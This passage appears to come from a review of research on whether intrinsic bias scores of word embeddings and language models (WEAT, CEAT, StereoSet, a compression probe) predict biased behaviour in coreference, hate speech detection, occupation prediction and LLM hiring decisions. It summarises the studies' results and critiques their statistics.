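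They then used these embeddings to train hundreds of systems for English coreference and for hate speech detection in English and Spanish. For each system, they compared the WEAT effect size with the gap in precision or recall between groups. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds.

No correlation between bias scores and biased behaviour held across tasks, languages and embedding methods. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with word2vec, but the same task showed none with fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the recall gap was positive for embeddings edited with Attract-Repel and negative for those trained on altered text. The Spanish systems showed no overall positive correlation for bias against women or migrants, though they supplied fewer data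 points. Bias scores therefore already failed to predict biased behaviour consistently in static embeddings, before anyone applied the tests to BERT.

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about 19 contextual models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They scored each gender, racial or religious group separately and measured bias as the variance between the groups' scores. The intrinsic scores were CEAT and a log-probability score like Kurita and colleagues'. The extrinsic scores were the rates at which two fine-tuned detectors wrongly labelled text about a group as toxic, and the toxicity and sentiment of text that the models generated about each group.

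The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, averaging 0.10 for CEAT and −0.08 for the log-probability score. For religion, all four correlations with the log-probability score were negative. StereoSet scores also did not predict stereotypes in generated text, with correlations of −0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion.

These figures are imprecise because only 12 of the models were tested on text generation. With 12 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and a measured correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The use of variance also hides which group the bias is against, so a model biased against women gets the same score as one equally biased against men.

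*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that intrinsic bias scores for contextual models often conflict, so they cannot all predict the same behaviour well.

### Do mismatched tests explain the weak correlations?

One reply is that tests of vectors and tests of behaviour often measure different biases. The WEAT word lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used cover careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts, while WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. A system could link *physician* with *he* without linking *algebra* with *he*.

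In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) tested this reply by taking the WEAT words from the task data. For WinoBias, they used its stereotypically male and female occupations, with *he*, *him*, *she* and *her* as attributes. For hate speech, they chose words typical of each group's tweets and words typical of hateful or harmless tweets. They generated 45 embeddings with the earlier study's two editing methods. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT scores and the task gaps across word2vec and fastText.

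| Task | Standard WEAT lists | Words from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

In coreference, the correlation went from almost none to strong when the words were matched. However, Katô and Miyao matched the words used for editing as well as those used for measuring. For the first column, they edited embeddings using words related to the standard lists, which may have had little effect on how the systems treated occupations. For the second, they moved the WinoBias occupations towards or away from gendered words, which should change both WEAT and the coreference gap. Measuring the same edited embeddings with both word lists would separate the effect of the editing words from that of the measuring words.

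A strong correlation also does not mean that a WEAT score of zero rules out biased behaviour. At a score of zero, the F1 gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was still about 0.1, or 10 points on the scale used in the first table. Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the coreference test with WEAT for this reason.

Matching the words to the task helped much less with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful, so a detector has to consider more than the associations of single words. They expected a larger racial association to widen the precision gap and narrow the recall gap, and the opposite for gender. They conclude that the results fit these expectations poorly because the correlations are small. But with words from the task, all eight WEAT correlations for precision and recall have the predicted sign, so the relationship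 may be real but too weak to be useful.

Cao and colleagues had tried a similar correction on contextual models. Most of their task measures concerned toxicity, but CEAT compared groups with pleasant and unpleasant words, so they replaced those words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from one of the toxicity datasets. The table shows how the correlations with CEAT changed.

| Task measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
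|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the Jigsaw toxicity detector | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Errors of the HateXplain detector | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

Eight of the nine correlations rose and one stayed the same, raising their average from 0.11 to 0.39. The definition of bias therefore seems to be part of the reason the correlations were weak, although many of the new values were still not significant.

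The evidence on mismatched groups and data is much weaker. When Cao and colleagues restricted the StereoSet comparison to racial groups that both tests covered, the two correlations rose from −0.08 to 0.19 and from −0.18 to 0.08. Using StereoSet's own sentences as prompts for the generated text raised the second correlation from −0.18 to 0.02. None of the new values differed significantly from zero, and with so few models the changes could be due to chance.

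### Extracting gender instead of measuring associations

Another possibility is that association scores measure the wrong property of the vectors. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) compared CEAT with a measure of how easily a classifier can learn gender from the vectors. They also debiased the task's training data and observed the effect on the vectors, reversing the usual experiment of debiasing the vectors and observing the effect on the task.

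Their measure, compression, rewards a classifier for learning gender from few examples. It works like this:

1. Train a classifier on a small part of the data and use it to predict the gender labels of the next part.
2. Count the bits needed to correct its predictions, which are few if it assigns high probability to the right labels.
3. Add the new part to the training data and repeat until the data run out.
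4. Divide the number of bits that the labels would take without the vectors by the total.

A compression of 4 means that the labels take a quarter as many bits to encode with the vectors as without them. The score is lower if the classifier needs many examples to learn the labels, whereas accuracy at the end of training does not reflect how many it needed.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on coreference and on predicting occupations from biographies, using original or debiased training data and many random seeds. They then froze RoBERTa and retrained the final classification layer on the original, biased data. The table gives R², the share of variation in task bias that each intrinsic measure explains, before and after this retraining.

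| Task bias | Compression | CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference: F1 gap | 0.821 → 0.709 | 0.246 → 0.005 |
| Occupations: sum of recall gaps between women and men | 0.049 → 0.449 | 0.022 → 0.036 |
| Occupations: correlation of recall gaps with the share of women | 0.046 → 0.304 | 0.042 → 0.049 |

Compression was the better predictor in every row, but for occupations it explained little until the final layer was retrained, because some of the debiasing had changed mainly that layer. When Orgad and colleagues discarded examples so that the training data had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, the correlation in the last row of the table fell from 0.76 to 0.32. Compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57, and retraining the final layer brought the correlation back to 0.70. The vectors still contained the gender information, and a classifier trained on biased data used it again.

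Removing names and gendered words from the biographies produced the opposite pattern. Compression fell to 1.70, but the correlation fell only to 0.70, and retraining barely changed the correlation (0.71). Compression is therefore a better guide to what a new classifier could do with the vectors than to what the current one does.

The coreference R² of 0.821 deserves some caution because the models fall into two groups. Those trained with gender-swapped data had an average compression of about 1.5 and an F1 gap of about 2.4 points, while the others had a compression of about 2 and a gap of about 7. A difference between two groups can produce a high R² even if compression predicts little within each group.

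The comparison with CEAT also favours compression, because Orgad and colleagues computed compression on the same texts as the task bias but CEAT on general word lists. In coreference, the classifier had to predict the stereotypical gender of WinoBias occupations, which is almost what the task gap measures. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the matched data may explain some of compression's advantage. A CEAT score based on WinoBias occupations would be a fairer comparison, given how much matching helped WEAT in coreference.

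Intrinsic measures other than association scores can also fail to predict task bias. Dawkins and colleagues measured intrinsic bias through BERT's next-sentence predictions, and found that task bias did not necessarily fall when intrinsic bias did. Biased vectors may still be harmful even if their scores correlate weakly with task bias. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers reduced a model's bias on one task, then fine-tuned it on another without further debiasing. Cao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that bias in the original model affects later tasks. An intrinsic score may be a poor measure of the bias that carries over.

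### Associations and decisions in large language models

Many current systems prompt a language model instead of training a new classifier, so task-specific training no longer contributes to the mismatch. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metric for a pretrained model and for its prompted behaviour, and found that bias can transfer from one to the other. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) still describes the evidence as mixed, with stronger links in prompted and generative tasks than after fine-tuning.

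In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured bias with prompts instead of vectors. They asked eight chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to assign words such as *wedding* and *office* to names such as Julia and Ben. They then asked the models to make related decisions, such as who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. They report that the word assignments correlated with embedding-based bias scores but predicted the decisions better than those scores did.

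The association and decision tasks were very similar, which may explain much of this. Both forced a choice between two people, with little evidence about either. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) separated the two tasks more clearly. It compared Chilean surnames that suggest high social status with common ones. For each surname, eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 probability points between levels of school or university prestige. In separate prompts, they scored applicants whose records were identical apart from the name.

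All eight models gave the elite surnames higher scores for high status, by an average of 6 to 62 points. But in five models, the surnames' effect on applicants' scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between association and decision bias was 0.20 across the eight models (p = 0.63) and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair (p = 0.57).

The correlations are weak evidence, because decision bias was close to zero in most models, leaving little variation to predict. The individual results are more informative. Gemini had the largest association, at 62 points, but almost no decision bias. This does not contradict Bai and colleagues, because a surname may matter less when the model is given an applicant's full record than when it must choose between two people with little information about either. The study also measured associations through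 prompts, so it does not test whether a score computed from the vectors would predict decisions better.

Studies that look inside the models find closer links between bias and behaviour. In the biographies experiment, An and colleagues found that a name's position along the gender direction correlated with the probability the model gave to some occupations. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) trained small neural networks on a model's internal vectors to predict whether it would choose a stereotyped answer, and most predicted its choices well. But those vectors came from the reasoning that led to the answer, so the networks may have detected the answer the model was about to give rather than a general bias.

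Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias that is present in the vectors but absent from the output. They built an expertise direction in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3-8B by subtracting the average vector of novices' statements from that of experts' statements. A typical novice statement was "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then measured how far a user's stated gender, race or income moved the model's vectors along this direction, and whether it changed the reading level of the answers.

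The paper concludes that demographic details affect the internal measure even where the reading level shows no difference. It is inconsistent about gender and race. Its abstract lists both among the attributes that influence the expertise measure, but a figure caption says the differences between gender and race groups were not significant. Income affected both the vectors and the reading level, so in that case the behavioural test detected the bias too.

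Fuentes and Mueller also steered the models while they judged résumés. In the smaller Gemma model, adding the expertise direction raised the share of candidates hired from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%. In Llama, subtracting it lowered the share from 95.3% to 41.2%, although the paper reports that Llama's ordinary hiring decisions relied on other attributes. A direction can therefore change decisions when researchers add or subtract it, even if the model otherwise makes little use of it. To show that a demographic difference in the vectors causes biased hiring, researchers would have to remove that difference and see whether the hiring gap shrinks.
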